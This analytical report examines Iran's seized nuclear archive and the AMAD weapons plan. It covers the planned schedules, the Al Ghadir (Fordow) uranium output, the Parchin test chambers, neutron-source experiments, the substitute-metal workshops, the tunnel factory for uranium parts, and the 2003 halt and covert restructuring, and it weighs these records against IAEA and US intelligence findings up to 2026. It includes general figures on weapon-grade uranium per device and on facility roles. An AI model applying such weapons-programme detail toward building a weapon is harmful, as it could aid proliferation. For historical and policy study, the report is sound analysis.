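The schedule was very ambitious. A pilot plant normally lets engineers find faults before they build at full scale, but work on the main plant was to start six months before the pilot plant was finished. The industrial model and the pilot plant were to be ready on the same day, which left no time to apply lessons from one to the other.

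The percentages suggest that the plan was unrealistic even on paper. Albright and his co-authors think the table dates from the first half of 2002. If its figures are consistent, it must date from before 18 March, because the expected progress of the model and the pilot plant should have reached 100% by then. At the time of the table, the planners expected the pilot plant to be only 38% finished, so they were counting on doing the remaining 62% of the work in eleven weeks at most.

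Progress was worst on the parts that came last. The industrial model had reached about three-quarters of its planned progress, the pilot plant about a tenth, and the main plant had not started. At the same average speed, work on the model would have finished around the beginning of 2003, nine months to a year late. The same calculation for the pilot plant gives about twenty years, which shows how little the team had done but is not a forecast, because building work often starts slowly. The table does not show how managers measured progress, so the percentages are best treated as rough.

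Other evidence supports the zero for the main plant. In 2009, Reuters reported that the IAEA had concluded from satellite images and information from member states that construction began in 2002, a little later than the table's planned start of September 2001. Satellite images from June 2004, three months after the planned finish, show two covered tunnel entrances and a heap of excavated earth. Images from March 2005 show little further tunnelling. Iran eventually built the plant, years later than planned.

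The deadline for the weapons themselves also moved. In the table from 1999 or early 2000, all the devices were due by the Iranian new year in March 2003. In the 2002 table, the deadline for Project 110 is 17 March 2004, so managers had apparently allowed themselves another year. This probably explains why the institute's first paper on the plan gives a 2003 deadline, while *Iranian Pathway to a Nuclear Weapon under the Amad Plan* (2019), a later summary by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the Institute for Science and International Security, gives early 2004. The institute considers the original timetable "overly ambitious", and Iran had no weapon by either date.

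### A separate fuel supply

The enrichment project was part of an attempt to give the weapons effort its own uranium supply outside safeguards. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the Gchine mine in southern Iran was to supply yellowcake, and the "green salt" project, which the IAEA already knew about, was to convert it. The uranium was then to be enriched to weapon grade in a tunnel complex near Qom, code-named Al Ghadir. Western leaders revealed this plant, later known as Fordow, in September 2009. Iran told the IAEA that construction had begun only in 2007 and that the plant was for low-enriched uranium.

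The military supply was not fully separate, however. According to handwritten notes that Israeli officials quoted to Albright, the planners at first meant Al Ghadir to start from natural uranium. A document that the Israelis date to 2001 then made the defence ministry responsible for enriching uranium from 3% to over 90%. The Atomic Energy Organization was to supply the 3% material and hand over its drawings and samples. This would have roughly tripled Al Ghadir's output of weapon-grade uranium, because the plant could have skipped the laborious early stages of enrichment. It would also have made the secret plant dependent on the organisation that dealt with the inspectors.

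Bergman calls this document a signed contract. Albright and his co-authors call it an undated draft for the two heads to sign. If they are right, it shows what officials proposed but does not prove that both sides agreed. Either way, the document refers to enrichment up to 90% as the Atomic Energy Organization's existing "task", which suggests that the civilian body had itself been planning to make weapon-grade uranium.

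The AMAD plan also had its own centrifuges, which appear in a video from the archive. Arnold and colleagues thought they looked like the IR-2, a known Iranian model, while Albright and colleagues thought they were too narrow to be that model. Neither group could say where Iran had tested them, and Arnold and colleagues did not know whether the centrifuges had ever held uranium gas. The video of centrifuge casings is therefore weak evidence that the military could enrich uranium by itself.

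According to Israeli officials, another document gives Al Ghadir's planned output as 45 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium hexafluoride a year. Hexafluoride is the gas that centrifuges process, and 45 kilograms of it contain about 30 kilograms of uranium. Albright and his co-authors assume 15 to 20 kilograms per weapon, so the plant could have supplied one or two weapons a year and would have needed at least two and a half years to supply five. Project 110 was to deliver five weapons in March 2004, but a plant that opened on schedule that month could not have produced enough uranium for them until late 2006. Iran would have needed another source of uranium, or most of its finished warheads would have had no cores.

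### Buying uranium and hiring experts

A footnote to the table from 1999 or early 2000 gives a requirement of 200 to 250 kilograms of enriched uranium, which Iran could buy abroad or produce at home. Albright and his co-authors take this to mean weapon-grade uranium, enough for 10 to 16 weapons, and infer that Iran would not have stopped at five. But the footnote does not specify the enrichment level. The figure works out to 40 to 50 kilograms for each of five weapons, so it might also reflect a cautious early design or large losses in manufacture.

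Arnold and colleagues report that another document set aside money to buy highly enriched uranium abroad. They do not give the amount, and in one passage they cite Israeli officials as their source for the document, so they may not have seen it. They know of nothing in the seized material that explains how Iran hoped to buy the uranium. They suggest that Iran might have approached a state, thieves with stolen material, or the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold Iran centrifuge technology.

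The budget line shows that officials took the idea of buying weapons-usable material seriously enough to plan for it. It makes an attempted purchase more plausible but does not show whether Iran found a seller or obtained any material. The 2007 US intelligence estimate had judged, with low confidence, that Iran had probably imported at least some such material, and with more confidence that it had not obtained enough for a weapon.

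Israeli officials told the Harvard team that more than a dozen foreign experts from several countries had helped the programme. Before 2018, Vyacheslav Danilenko was the only such expert from the Soviet weapons programme who was publicly known. Both he and Iran say that he worked on making tiny diamonds with explosives. The Harvard team found no evidence that any foreign government had helped. Its report does not name the other experts or describe what each of them did, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were central to the work or gave occasional advice.

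### Why so early, and why only five?

Arnold and colleagues found the timing of Iran's decision to build nuclear weapons puzzling. In their view, most states make that decision once their experts have developed the technology and the fissile material is available or soon will be. Iran decided in the late 1990s, when it had no working centrifuges to produce the material and had made little progress on design. The decision also clearly violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Iran was taking a large political risk long before it could expect any benefit.

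The Harvard team considers several motives, including fear of Iraq, fear of the United States and Israel, and a wish for more freedom to act in the region. It gives more attention to foreign help. Iran had recently received a second set of goods and information from Khan's network, including more help with centrifuges and instructions for casting uranium metal into weapon parts. The set may also have included a bomb design. This might have led Iranian leaders to think they were closer to a weapon than they were, especially if they expected to buy the uranium.

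The decision may also not have been final. If Albright and his co-authors are right that a test needed separate approval, the council could have authorised the factories and the research while leaving the decision to test for later. The documents describe the technical programme but contain little about the original debate, so they do not show which explanation is right.

The Harvard team was also surprised by the modest goal of five ten-kiloton weapons. The foreign designs Iran obtained should have allowed a much higher yield. But Iran obtained them after the initial decision, so ten kilotons may have been a cautious first figure that nobody later revised. The team suggests that five weapons, too, may have been a minimum that the experts were confident they could deliver. The institute likewise calls five an initial goal, and Bergman's experts thought the planned infrastructure was far larger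 than five bombs required.

These readings are plausible, and the size of the planned metal workshops supports them. But Al Ghadir's planned output, enough for only one or two weapons a year, points to a slower build-up.

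## What the technical records say about progress toward a weapon

The planning papers show what Iran's managers wanted to build, and the seized photographs, videos, test reports and memos are evidence of how much their engineers had finished when most of the work stopped in late 2003.

Arnold and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the Final Assessment's conclusion about how far Iran had got "was not correct". They wrote that the documents appear to show that Iran had finished designing its weapon and was preparing the facilities to manufacture it. They add that hardly any centrifuges were running at the time, so Iran had barely begun to produce the uranium its weapons needed. Unless it could buy the material abroad, Iran could not have built a bomb in 2003.

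The Harvard team based its judgement on the documents "as presented and assessed by Israeli officials". The officials showed the team a few originals and copies of some papers and photographs, but nobody on the team read Farsi. The Institute for Science and International Security obtained copies of selected documents, worked from translations and compared the photographs with satellite images. Its papers are therefore the better guide to what outsiders could check, although Israel had chosen much of the material.

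| Element | Final Assessment, 2015 | What the seized material reportedly adds | What outsiders have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive chambers at Parchin | Strong signs of one chamber | Proof of that chamber, and a second one | Photographs that match satellite images |
| Neutron source | Reports of experiments, but no conclusion | Explosive tests in 2003 | A safety report and five slides |
| Shaping metal parts | Preparatory work without nuclear material | Extensive practice with a substitute metal | Memos and photographs from a workshop |
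| Factory for uranium parts | No mention | A tunnel under construction at Parchin | About 40 pages, with a plan that matches satellite images |
| Warhead design | "Incomplete and fragmented" computer modelling | A finished design that drew on foreign ones | Very little, because Israel obscured the details |
| Fitting the warhead to the Shahab-3 | Detailed studies in 2002 and 2003 | A separate project for this work | An organisation chart |

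### The test chambers at Parchin

Engineers developing an implosion weapon run many explosive tests without fissile material. A closed steel chamber contains the blast and any contamination. After visiting the disputed building at Parchin in 2015, the IAEA acquired satellite images that supported earlier signs that the building had held such a chamber.

The seized material includes photographs of the chamber inside that building, which Iranian documents call Taleghan 1. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2018), in *New Information about the Parchin Site*, list nine features that tie the photographs to the building in satellite images, including a row of windows, two vent stacks and an earth bank faced with concrete. In the photographs, the chamber stands slightly off the building's centre line, as it does in a satellite image from 2000, when construction had just begun. Albright and colleagues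 conclude that Iran falsely denied the building had held a chamber. Anyone with the same images can repeat the comparison, which makes it some of the best evidence to come out of the archive.

The chamber was already known from a drawing the Associated Press published in 2012, and the IAEA had privately received at least one picture of it. The archive also revealed a second, smaller chamber in a nearby building, Taleghan 2, together with an X-ray system for filming explosions. The IAEA had never visited this building, but the institute had studied it from satellite images in 2017 and thought it was probably a hall for experiments with projectiles. The institute had correctly linked the building to weapons research but guessed the wrong experiments, because the exterior gave few clues to the work inside.

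The photographs show the equipment but provide much less evidence of what Iran tested with it. The description of the second chamber's purpose comes from a handout that Israel gave to journalists. Arnold and colleagues suggest that Iran may have used the large chamber more for neutron experiments than for testing a complete implosion system.

### Neutron sources

A neutron source releases a burst of neutrons to start the chain reaction at the right moment. In 2015 the IAEA had reports from member states that Iran had experimented with sources driven by explosives. It reached no conclusion about the reports and considered one of the indicators weaker than it had before. Iran said it had done no such work, practical or theoretical.

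Two of the seized documents contradict that denial. One is a safety report on an experiment in the large Parchin chamber on 15 February 2003. Its author mentions a "neutron source" and once refers to the "raw material" as "U", which Albright and colleagues take to mean uranium. He found radiation levels within the safety limits and authorised regular tests in the chamber. When the IAEA tested samples from the building twelve years later, it found two particles of what appeared to be processed natural uranium, too few to support a conclusion.

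The other document is a presentation dated 22 May 2003, with slides titled "Results of Taleghan Test". Israel released five of the ten or more slides. They show neutron detectors around the chamber and a control point in a tent outside. The slides are good evidence that Iran ran such a test, but Albright and colleagues describe no readings from the detectors, so the slides do little to show that the source worked. The institute thinks work at Parchin ended before Iran had finished these experiments.

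The IAEA has since gone well beyond its 2015 findings. According to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), the agency now believes that in 2003 Iran used undeclared uranium to make neutron sources at Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran, and tested them with explosives. The Inquirer reports that the agency described these tests as "small-scale".

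The agency also revised its account of Marivan, an outdoor test site. In 2015 it had information about at least one large explosive experiment there in 2003. It now assesses that Iran carried out four tests of full-scale implosion systems that year, without weapons-grade uranium. It believes Iran planned another test with some nuclear material, but does not know whether that test happened.

These findings are not fully independent of the archive, because the IAEA has a complete copy of the seized material. The Jerusalem Post's account of the 2025 report dates one neutron source test to 15 February 2003. The Iranian safety report gives the same date, so the agency may well have relied on that document.

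The agency also has physical evidence from Marivan. Its inspectors found man-made uranium particles there in 2020, and at two other undeclared sites (IAEA, 2025). In its official reply, Iran blamed sabotage for the contamination. The particles show that someone brought processed uranium to Marivan, but they cannot show what it was for.

### Practising with a substitute metal

Making the core of a uranium weapon requires melting, casting and machining uranium metal. In 2015 the IAEA had information that Iran had done preparatory work on such parts without using nuclear material. Iran told the agency that it had done no metalwork specifically for nuclear devices and refused to discuss similar work for other purposes.

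Arnold and colleagues report that Iran did most of its major casting and machining experiments with substitutes such as tungsten because it feared that uranium would leave detectable traces. At least some of this work took place at Shahid Mahallati, a workshop in a missile-industry complex near Tehran. The IAEA apparently did not know about the workshop before Israel seized the records.

*Shahid Mahallati* (Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, 2020) uses Iranian memos to trace the construction of a workshop. In June 2002 an official proposed a "temporary workshop" where staff could gain experience "with metals similar to the main metal and with the main metal". Albright, Burkhard and Pabian read "main metal" as code for uranium. By 30 April 2003, according to a progress report, everything was complete except the main ventilation filters. Satellite images show the same fence, ducting and covered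 pits as the Iranian photographs. The planners also prepared a cover story that the workshop would make titanium, which requires similar methods.

Other photographs show molten metal and cast parts. The institute could not identify the metal, judge the quality of the parts or establish whether the workshop had ever handled uranium. Israeli officials made stronger claims. One told Albright that the amount of work with substitutes was "massive", and others said the workshop was ready to process uranium and waiting for orders. The claim that the metal was tungsten also seems to come from the Israeli briefing rather than from the photographs.

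Practice with a substitute would not have prepared staff for every difficulty of working with uranium metal, which oxidises easily and can catch fire. The Harvard team found it odd that Iran had started building a large factory for uranium parts without first working with real uranium on a smaller scale. The team wondered whether Iran had hidden such work or had expected foreign experts to make up for the lack of experience.

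The Shahid Mahallati papers, which the institute published a year later, show that Iran planned a pilot plant for uranium but decided to build it only after construction of the main factory had begun. The institute could not explain the delay, but suggested that Iran may have realised its existing experience was inadequate.

### The tunnel that nobody recognised

Iran was building the main factory, Shahid Boroujerdi, in a tunnel complex at Parchin. Albright, Heinonen and colleagues, in *Summary of Report*, examined about 40 pages on the project and concluded that the factory was most likely meant to produce uranium parts for weapons in quantity. The pages describe underground workshops for melting, casting and shaping metal. The tunnel plan matches commercial satellite images.

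Construction of the tunnel began on 30 April 2002 and was due to finish on 20 May 2003. According to a progress report written three weeks before the deadline, builders had finished lining two of the workshops and were still working on the others. Israeli officials told the Harvard team that Iran had bought the equipment but had not installed it when the halt order came. The institute knows of no equipment installed there either, and the records it saw do not show whether Iran finished the tunnel.

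The officials also told Arnold and colleagues that both Israel and the United States had known about the tunnel but had not identified it as nuclear. The mistake is understandable, because an empty tunnel at a military complex could have had many uses. Even so, two governments that believed they knew the programme well had failed for about fifteen years to recognise one of its most important factories. Arnold and colleagues say this raises doubts about whether anyone can be confident that there are no other secret facilities.

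Satellite images alone had not shown what the tunnel was for, but once analysts had the Iranian plan, they could use the images to confirm the tunnel's location and layout.

### The frozen design and the missile

According to an Israeli assessment that Arnold and colleagues report, Iran acquired several foreign weapon designs, developed its own from them and froze one for its first weapons. Engineers freeze a design when they stop changing it so that others can prepare to produce it.

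The IAEA had seen only partial computer modelling when it wrote the Final Assessment. It had information that Iran may have received a weapon design from a clandestine supply network in the early 1990s, but found no Iranian activities it could trace directly to such a design. If the Israeli account is right, the Final Assessment seriously underestimated Iran's design work.

Outsiders are also least able to check the claim that the design was complete. To protect classified information, Israeli officials blurred weapon design details in the papers they showed the Harvard team, so the team had to rely on Israeli experts for this claim. At their July 2018 briefing for reporters, Israeli officials would not say whether the foreign blueprints could have produced a working bomb.

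"Completed" may also overstate how ready the design was. Managers can freeze a design before they have shown that every part works, and the neutron source experiments were apparently unfinished. Arnold and colleagues themselves report that the programme's leaders still saw technical gaps in late 2003.

The archive seems to have added least to what was known about fitting the warhead to the Shahab-3. The alleged studies documents had already covered this work in detail, though some critics call the missile drawing among them a forgery. The Harvard team reports only that a separate project handled the work. The team was not briefed on fast-acting detonators or the warhead's firing system, so its report gives no reason to revise what the IAEA said about either.

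### How much was new?

In *Making Sense of Netanyahu's Strange Slideshow*, an interview given on the day of Netanyahu's speech, James Acton (2018), a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that everything in the speech appeared broadly consistent with earlier IAEA reports. He had not had time to compare the two point by point, and he assumed that Israel had shown only a small part of what it held. Israel had released more documents by July, and he thought they appeared to confirm that the IAEA had understood the programme remarkably well.

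The Harvard team agrees with part of this. Arnold and colleagues write that public sources had "foreshadowed" much of the archive, and that intelligence agencies and the IAEA had uncovered nearly all of Iran's work on producing fissile material. Acton was mainly talking about which activities Iran had pursued, and he was largely right about that. The Final Assessment mentions all six elements in the table except the uranium-parts factory. The Harvard team's main objection is about how far the work had gone. Acton could hardly have judged that from the speech, and the institute published its studies of the tunnel and the workshop only in 2019 and 2020.

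The archive looks more surprising when judged by the number of sites it revealed. In *Unknown Amad Sites, Prior to the Nuclear Archive Seizure*, Albright and Burkhard list 20 main facilities and say that nine were completely unknown before the seizure. Outsiders knew that three others existed but not where they were, and knew the location and some of the activities of another seven. However, the nine appear to include Al Ghadir, publicly known since 2009 as Fordow, and the Parchin tunnel, which was visible in satellite images. Albright and Burkhard count both as missed because nobody had connected them to the AMAD plan. Excluding these two leaves seven completely unknown sites, still a large share of the programme.

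Acton and the Harvard team can therefore both be right about most of the evidence. The Final Assessment's phrase "technical competences and capabilities" could cover the test chambers and perhaps even the pilot workshop. Albright and colleagues omit this phrase in the introduction to their Parchin paper and describe the IAEA as having found only "feasibility and simple scientific studies", which exaggerates the contradiction.

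The tunnel is much harder to reconcile with the IAEA's wording. Albright, Heinonen and colleagues say in their full report on the site that it stands in "sharp contradiction" to the Final Assessment. They have a good case, because a country does not need a production plant to study whether a weapon is feasible. If the tunnel documents are authentic and the institute has read their purpose correctly, the Harvard team's judgement holds even without the frozen design. The IAEA would then have erred because it did not know what the tunnel was for.

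In June 2025 the IAEA said three undeclared locations had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s. But according to Albright and colleagues, its report names only one AMAD site beyond the four the agency had been investigating, so the report apparently contains no conclusion about the tunnel.

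## What the records say about the 2003 halt and later concealment

In late 2003, before Iran had installed any equipment in the Parchin tunnel, senior officials ordered the halt. The IAEA described that order in 2011, seven years before the seizure, but the archive includes papers from the weeks when the managers of Project 110, the warhead effort, were deciding what to close and what to keep. Specialists largely agree about what these papers contain but disagree about whether Iran's weapons programme ended in 2003 or continued in another form.

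### The meetings of August and September 2003

Project 110's technical committee met eight times in August and September 2003. American troops had taken Baghdad that April, and IAEA inspectors were asking to visit more Iranian sites, including military ones. According to an Iranian document cited by Albright and colleagues, who published the papers in October 2018, the committee held these "intensive meetings" after "new instructions by the Minister of Defense". The researchers do not reproduce the instructions, so readers can only infer them from the committee's response.

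The minister was Ali Shamkhani. In October 2025 he said on Iranian television that if he could go back to the 1990s, he would support developing a nuclear bomb, according to *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, a paper from the Israeli research institute INSS. His remark implies that he did not support one at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the signed documents that Bergman says are in the archive.

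The minutes show the committee working out which activities it could defend in public. Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, who had helped set up the neutron detectors at Parchin, wanted to distinguish "overt" from "covert" work. A Dr Majid defined overt activities as those the staff could explain "as part of something else", so that "we would have an excuse for them". A Dr Masoud said neutron research had to be covert because "we have no explanation" for it. Mohammad-Mehdi Hadavi, a defence ministry official, assured the others that the number of staff would not fall and that "the structure will not become smaller".

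Outsiders have seen these remarks only as excerpts on an Israeli slide, in Israel's translation. Israel did not give Albright and his co-authors the Farsi original, so they could not check the wording or read what else the members said. If the excerpts are accurate, they are hard to explain innocently, since researchers with a civilian purpose would not need to look for an excuse. Hadavi's assurance is weaker evidence, because he may just have been calming colleagues who feared for their jobs.

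### The restructuring paper

The meetings produced a paper titled "Re-Planning 110 According to New Instructions". It is better evidence than the minutes because the Institute for Science and International Security obtained the Farsi text and had a professional translator check Israel's version.

The paper divides the work into a covert part, with a "secret structure and goals", and an overt part with a regular structure. The covert part was to aim at "the completion of the existing timetable of building nuclear weapons". Managers separated "contaminating" from "non-contaminating" work and scheduled the contaminating work for later. They also wanted the work to be portable so that staff could avoid espionage and leave "no identifiable traces".

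In spring 2003 the IAEA found particles of highly enriched uranium at several places, although Iran had said that it had used no nuclear material in its domestically made centrifuges. At Kalaye Electric, a secret centrifuge workshop, fresh paint and new tiles had covered up only some of the evidence. These findings showed Iran that even traces of material could reveal its work. Albright and his co-authors regard the risk of contamination as a basic test for deciding which work to hide. The translated text may also mean that managers divided the covert work itself and planned to start with the part less likely to cause contamination.

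For the overt part, the paper proposed creating two university centres, an "Institute for Applied Physics" and a "Center for Shock and Explosion Technology Research", and using an existing chemical engineering and materials centre at Malek Ashtar University in Tehran. The new centres would have no administrative link to Project 110, but managers were to choose the centres' supervisor in accordance with the project's "executor", which some translators render as "commander". The scientists could have published ordinary research on shock waves or neutrons while the weapons managers kept a say in who led them.

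The aims remained military. The paper lists three plans: Sareb 1, a system for a "static test of the product"; Sareb 2, a system to fit a warhead; and Sareb 3, a Shahab-3 missile warhead containing that system. An Israeli slide describes Sareb 1 as a device for a nuclear test, which is plausible but more explicit than the Iranian wording.

The paper is a poor guide to what happened next. Project 110's existing deadline was March 2004, about six months away, and Iran had neither the enriched uranium for a weapon nor a working factory to shape it. The covert part could not have met that deadline, whatever the committee intended. The paper's writers may have wanted to reassure their superiors, or themselves, that the reorganisation would do little harm to the work.

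### Fakhrizadeh's note and the demolition at Lavisan-Shian

On 16 October 2003 Hassan Rouhani told the IAEA that Iran would fully disclose its nuclear activities within the following week. On 21 October Iran told the British, French and German foreign ministers in Tehran that it would suspend enrichment. On 25 October Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of the AMAD plan, wrote that "the general aim is to announce the closure" of the project, and that "special activities" would continue under the title of scientific know-how development.

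In the published translation, an ellipsis separates the mention of the closure from that of the special activities, and the quoted text does not define those activities. Judging by the restructuring paper, they were very probably parts of the warhead work. The note is also the best evidence that Fakhrizadeh, and not only a technical committee, meant to continue after the public announcement.

Between late 2003 and mid-2004, Iran demolished about half a dozen buildings at Lavisan-Shian, the Tehran site where the Physics Research Centre had worked before the AMAD plan. It scraped the ground, later built a sports complex there, and refused to let inspectors sample the rubble. Satellite images recorded the demolition, so the evidence for it does not depend on the archive. The demolition shows that Iran was hiding past work, but not whether that work continued, because Iran would have had reason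 to clean up the site in either case.

### Halted or reoriented?

Albright and his co-authors concluded in 2018 that Iran had broken up and reoriented the AMAD plan, and that the halt order did not end its weapons effort. They described the work after 2003 as smaller, more dispersed and more research-oriented, aimed at removing scientific bottlenecks and keeping expertise. Arnold and the rest of the Harvard team wrote in 2019 that the archive "confirms major activities stopped in late 2003", but they also found that Iran had continued "coordinated efforts" to fill technical gaps. One example was a programme to measure neutrons better, which had a civilian justification but would also have helped develop a neutron source for a weapon.

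These accounts are closer than their headlines suggest. Both describe an end to the large facilities and a decision to continue some research. Much of the dispute is about what to call the result:

| Meaning of "programme" | State after late 2003 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Factories, large test sites and the schedule for five weapons | Stopped | The IAEA's account of the halt order; Parchin factory never equipped by then |
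| Directed research on weapon problems | Planned to continue on a smaller scale, with some later work reported | The 2003 papers; IAEA findings about later modelling |
| People, records and know-how | Largely preserved | The archive itself; reported transfers of staff |

The 2003 papers are strong evidence that managers planned that autumn to continue the work, but much weaker evidence that their staff were still doing it in 2005. In the 2018 paper, Albright and his co-authors cite no seized record of an experiment or calculation carried out after October 2003. For later activity, they rely on the IAEA and on documents that the Times of London obtained in 2009.

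One of the Times documents, reportedly from 2007, is a four-year plan for "special neutron-related activities". It has several features in common with the restructuring paper. It proposes mobile laboratories, cooperation with universities and a titanium compound that would avoid uranium contamination, and it recommends hiring people who had worked on earlier calculations. If it is authentic, it is good evidence that the reorganisation took effect. But it is another plan, and it suggests that four years after the halt order the neutron group had still not decided where to hold experiments that the institute could not host.

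The IAEA's finding that Iran modelled a nuclear explosive device between 2005 and 2009 is stronger evidence of actual work, and the agency reached it before Israel seized the archive. In its Final Assessment, however, the agency concluded that activities after 2003 were not part of a coordinated effort. Arnold and colleagues conclude that some were. The 2003 papers support their conclusion, at least for the start of the period, because they describe managers dividing up the work and planning to supervise both parts.

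Albright and his co-authors go further, writing that nothing shows the programme was ever "fully halted", even by 2018. Their wording is slightly softer in their March 2019 summary, where they write that the programme "did not come to a complete halt" and that evidence of a full halt is lacking. In the 2018 paper they criticise supporters of the nuclear deal for treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Their own statement has a similar weakness, since a lack of proof that work stopped does not show that it continued. They acknowledge that the archive does not settle the programme's current status.

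Arnold and colleagues are more cautious about intent. The documents they know of largely end around 2006, and they found little in them about what Iran's leaders wanted after the halt order. Some leaders may still have wanted to build weapons. Others may have preferred to keep the option open while remaining within the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the government may never have made a formal choice. The team also did not know whether technical experts had decided on their own to fill the gaps or the highest officials had approved it. If the experts acted alone, the later research is much weaker evidence of state policy.

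The reason for the halt is also uncertain. The Harvard team suggests fear of an American attack, the new inspections, the talks with the Europeans, the lack of a quick route to fissile material, and the discovery that members of Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network were talking to the United States. Fear of attack might equally have led Iran to hurry towards a bomb. The lack of fissile material helps explain why it did not, because finishing a warhead sooner would have been of little use without a core.

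### Was the 2007 estimate wrong?

Albright and his co-authors say that the 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate was wrong to judge both that Iran had halted the programme in 2003 and that it had not restarted it by mid-2007. The institute's paper says that Britain, France, Germany and Israel all believed that work had continued on a reduced scale, and that the archive proves them right.

The estimate's footnote is a weak defence. It defined the programme to include weapon design and covert enrichment, not just factories or large projects. That definition would cover secret research on a warhead's neutron source and perhaps early work on the hidden plant at Fordow.

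The estimate allowed for some of this, since two of the bodies behind it had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme. The archive confirms the estimate's most important finding, that Iran stopped its large effort to make weapons in 2003. But the unqualified first clause was too strong if the planned covert research went ahead, which is likely, though the published seized documents do not prove it. "Halted its effort to build weapons, while probably continuing some research" would have fitted the evidence better and might have caused less trouble in 2007.

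### From the AMAD plan to SPND

The case for continuity also rests on AMAD's successor organisations. The IAEA traced Fakhrizadeh's group from the AMAD plan to a defence ministry body called SADAT, then to Malek Ashtar University in 2008 and SPND in 2011. A leaked December 2005 memo from Fakhrizadeh to the heads of SADAT's 12 departments gives some idea of the group's size. In another letter, he reprimanded the departments' staff for using military scientists' real names.

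Albright and his co-authors reproduce a seized list of officials who, according to Israel, later ran parts of SPND. The list includes Abbasi-Davani and Hadavi, who had both spoken at the 2003 meetings, and Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, whom Israeli experts identify in a photograph of an X-ray test at Parchin. Tehranchi once headed Shahid Beheshti University, and the 2007 neutron plan mentions a research agreement with that university.

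Israeli officials told the Harvard team that about 70% of the AMAD plan's staff had transferred to SPND. This estimate did not come from the archive, and the team gives no figures to check it against. Even if accurate, it shows that Iran kept the people together but does not show that they kept working on weapons. The defence ministry might well have assigned several hundred idle physicists and explosives engineers to other military research. Arnold and colleagues conclude only that Iran was in a strong position to restart the programme if it chose to and could obtain fissile material.

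### US intelligence judgements in 2025 and 2026

The United States received a full copy of the seized material, but its intelligence agencies still held that Iran had halted its weapons programme. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised the programme "he suspended in 2003", as Antiwar.com reported in *US Intelligence Says Iran Is ‘Not Building a Nuclear Weapon’*. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) is compatible with a halt, since it dates the "structured" programme to no later than the early 2000s.

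In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and on 28 February 2026 they began a second, larger war, in which Israel killed Khamenei. In written testimony that March, Gabbard (2026) stated that Iran had not tried to rebuild its enrichment capability since the 2025 strikes. She added that the agencies were still watching for signs of whether Iran's leaders would authorise a weapons programme, which implies they had not seen such a decision. AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026) noted that she left the enrichment finding out of her spoken remarks and that it contradicted President Trump's justification for the war.

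The agencies were less reassuring about Iran's intentions. The annual threat assessment, ODNI (2026), reported that before the second war Iran intended to try to recover from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure, but did not report that Iran had resumed work on a weapon. At the March hearing, CIA director John Ratcliffe said he had seen no evidence that Iran had given up its nuclear ambitions, according to California Insider's *Iran Regime ‘Intact but Largely Degraded,’ Intelligence Director Gabbard Says*.

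By July 2026, US intelligence believed that Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, wanted a nuclear warhead small enough for a long-range missile. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, cites officials as saying that much of the information about his views dated from before the war. The report does not describe any new warhead work.

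None of these judgements rules out the kind of research the 2003 papers describe. A government can refrain from building or authorising a weapon while its scientists study neutron sources. Inspectors cannot rule it out either. In 2026 the IAEA told member states that it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" in Iran, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*. In November it still could not verify an underground enrichment plant or account for about 441 kilograms of enriched uranium, International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reported.

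### The cover story for the Gchine mine

A seized record sets out a plan to deceive inspectors about Gchine, a uranium mine and yellowcake plant in southern Iran, and outsiders can compare the plan with what Iran later told the inspectors. According to the record, after an act of the Supreme National Security Council, senior officials decided to move the project from the military to the Atomic Energy Organization, which was then to declare the mine and plant to the IAEA as its own. The transfer began on 18 March 2003, five months before the Project 110 meetings.

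According to Iran, whose account the IAEA summarised in February 2008, the Atomic Energy Organization had always owned Gchine and had hired a company called Kimia Maadan to build the plant under a three-year contract that ended in June 2003. Iran said the company then closed, and supplied a document dating the deregistration to 8 June 2003.

In *Gchine Coverup*, Albright and Burkhard (2020) examined a seized notice about a company called Kimia Maadan Natanz, which was probably Iran's supposed contractor. The typed text announces the company's dissolution on 7 February 2002, but above that date someone has written 8 June 2003 in blue ink, the date Iran gave the IAEA. If the contractor had closed on the earlier date, it would not have existed for the last 16 months of its contract.

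Albright and Burkhard checked the dates against Iran's online register of legal notices. The typed notice is number 32/40479, and number 32/40478 in the register is dated 7 February 2002. Two notices from 8 June 2003 have much lower numbers, 32/9117 and 32/9148. These numbers strongly support the typed date. Albright and Burkhard also found it suspicious that the register had no entry for the company in 2003, but this is weaker evidence because the company's notice is missing from February 2002 as well.

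They had not seen the document that Iran gave to the IAEA, and they could not tell who made the changes or when. The page therefore looks like a draft for a falsified record but does not prove that Iran submitted the finished version. The transfer record is more important because it sets out the false declaration in advance. The civilian label also allowed Iran to keep Gchine, its only domestic uranium mine close to operating.

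### Advance knowledge of the inspectors' questions

Some of the archive's binders hold Iran's correspondence with the IAEA. Israeli officials told Arnold and colleagues that the binders also contain evidence that Iran had penetrated the agency and sometimes knew in advance which questions inspectors would ask or which sites they would request to visit. The Harvard report describes no document that shows this. If the officials are right, Iran could have prepared its answers and cleaned up sites before inspectors arrived, and the agency's failure to find something would be weaker evidence that it wasn't there.

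The IAEA made a related accusation in a confidential report circulated on 31 May 2025, saying it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, confirmed on 9 June that the matter went back several years and called Iran's conduct "clearly incompatible with the spirit of cooperation", according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). The agency documents are separate from the Israeli nuclear documents that Iran announced in June it had obtained.

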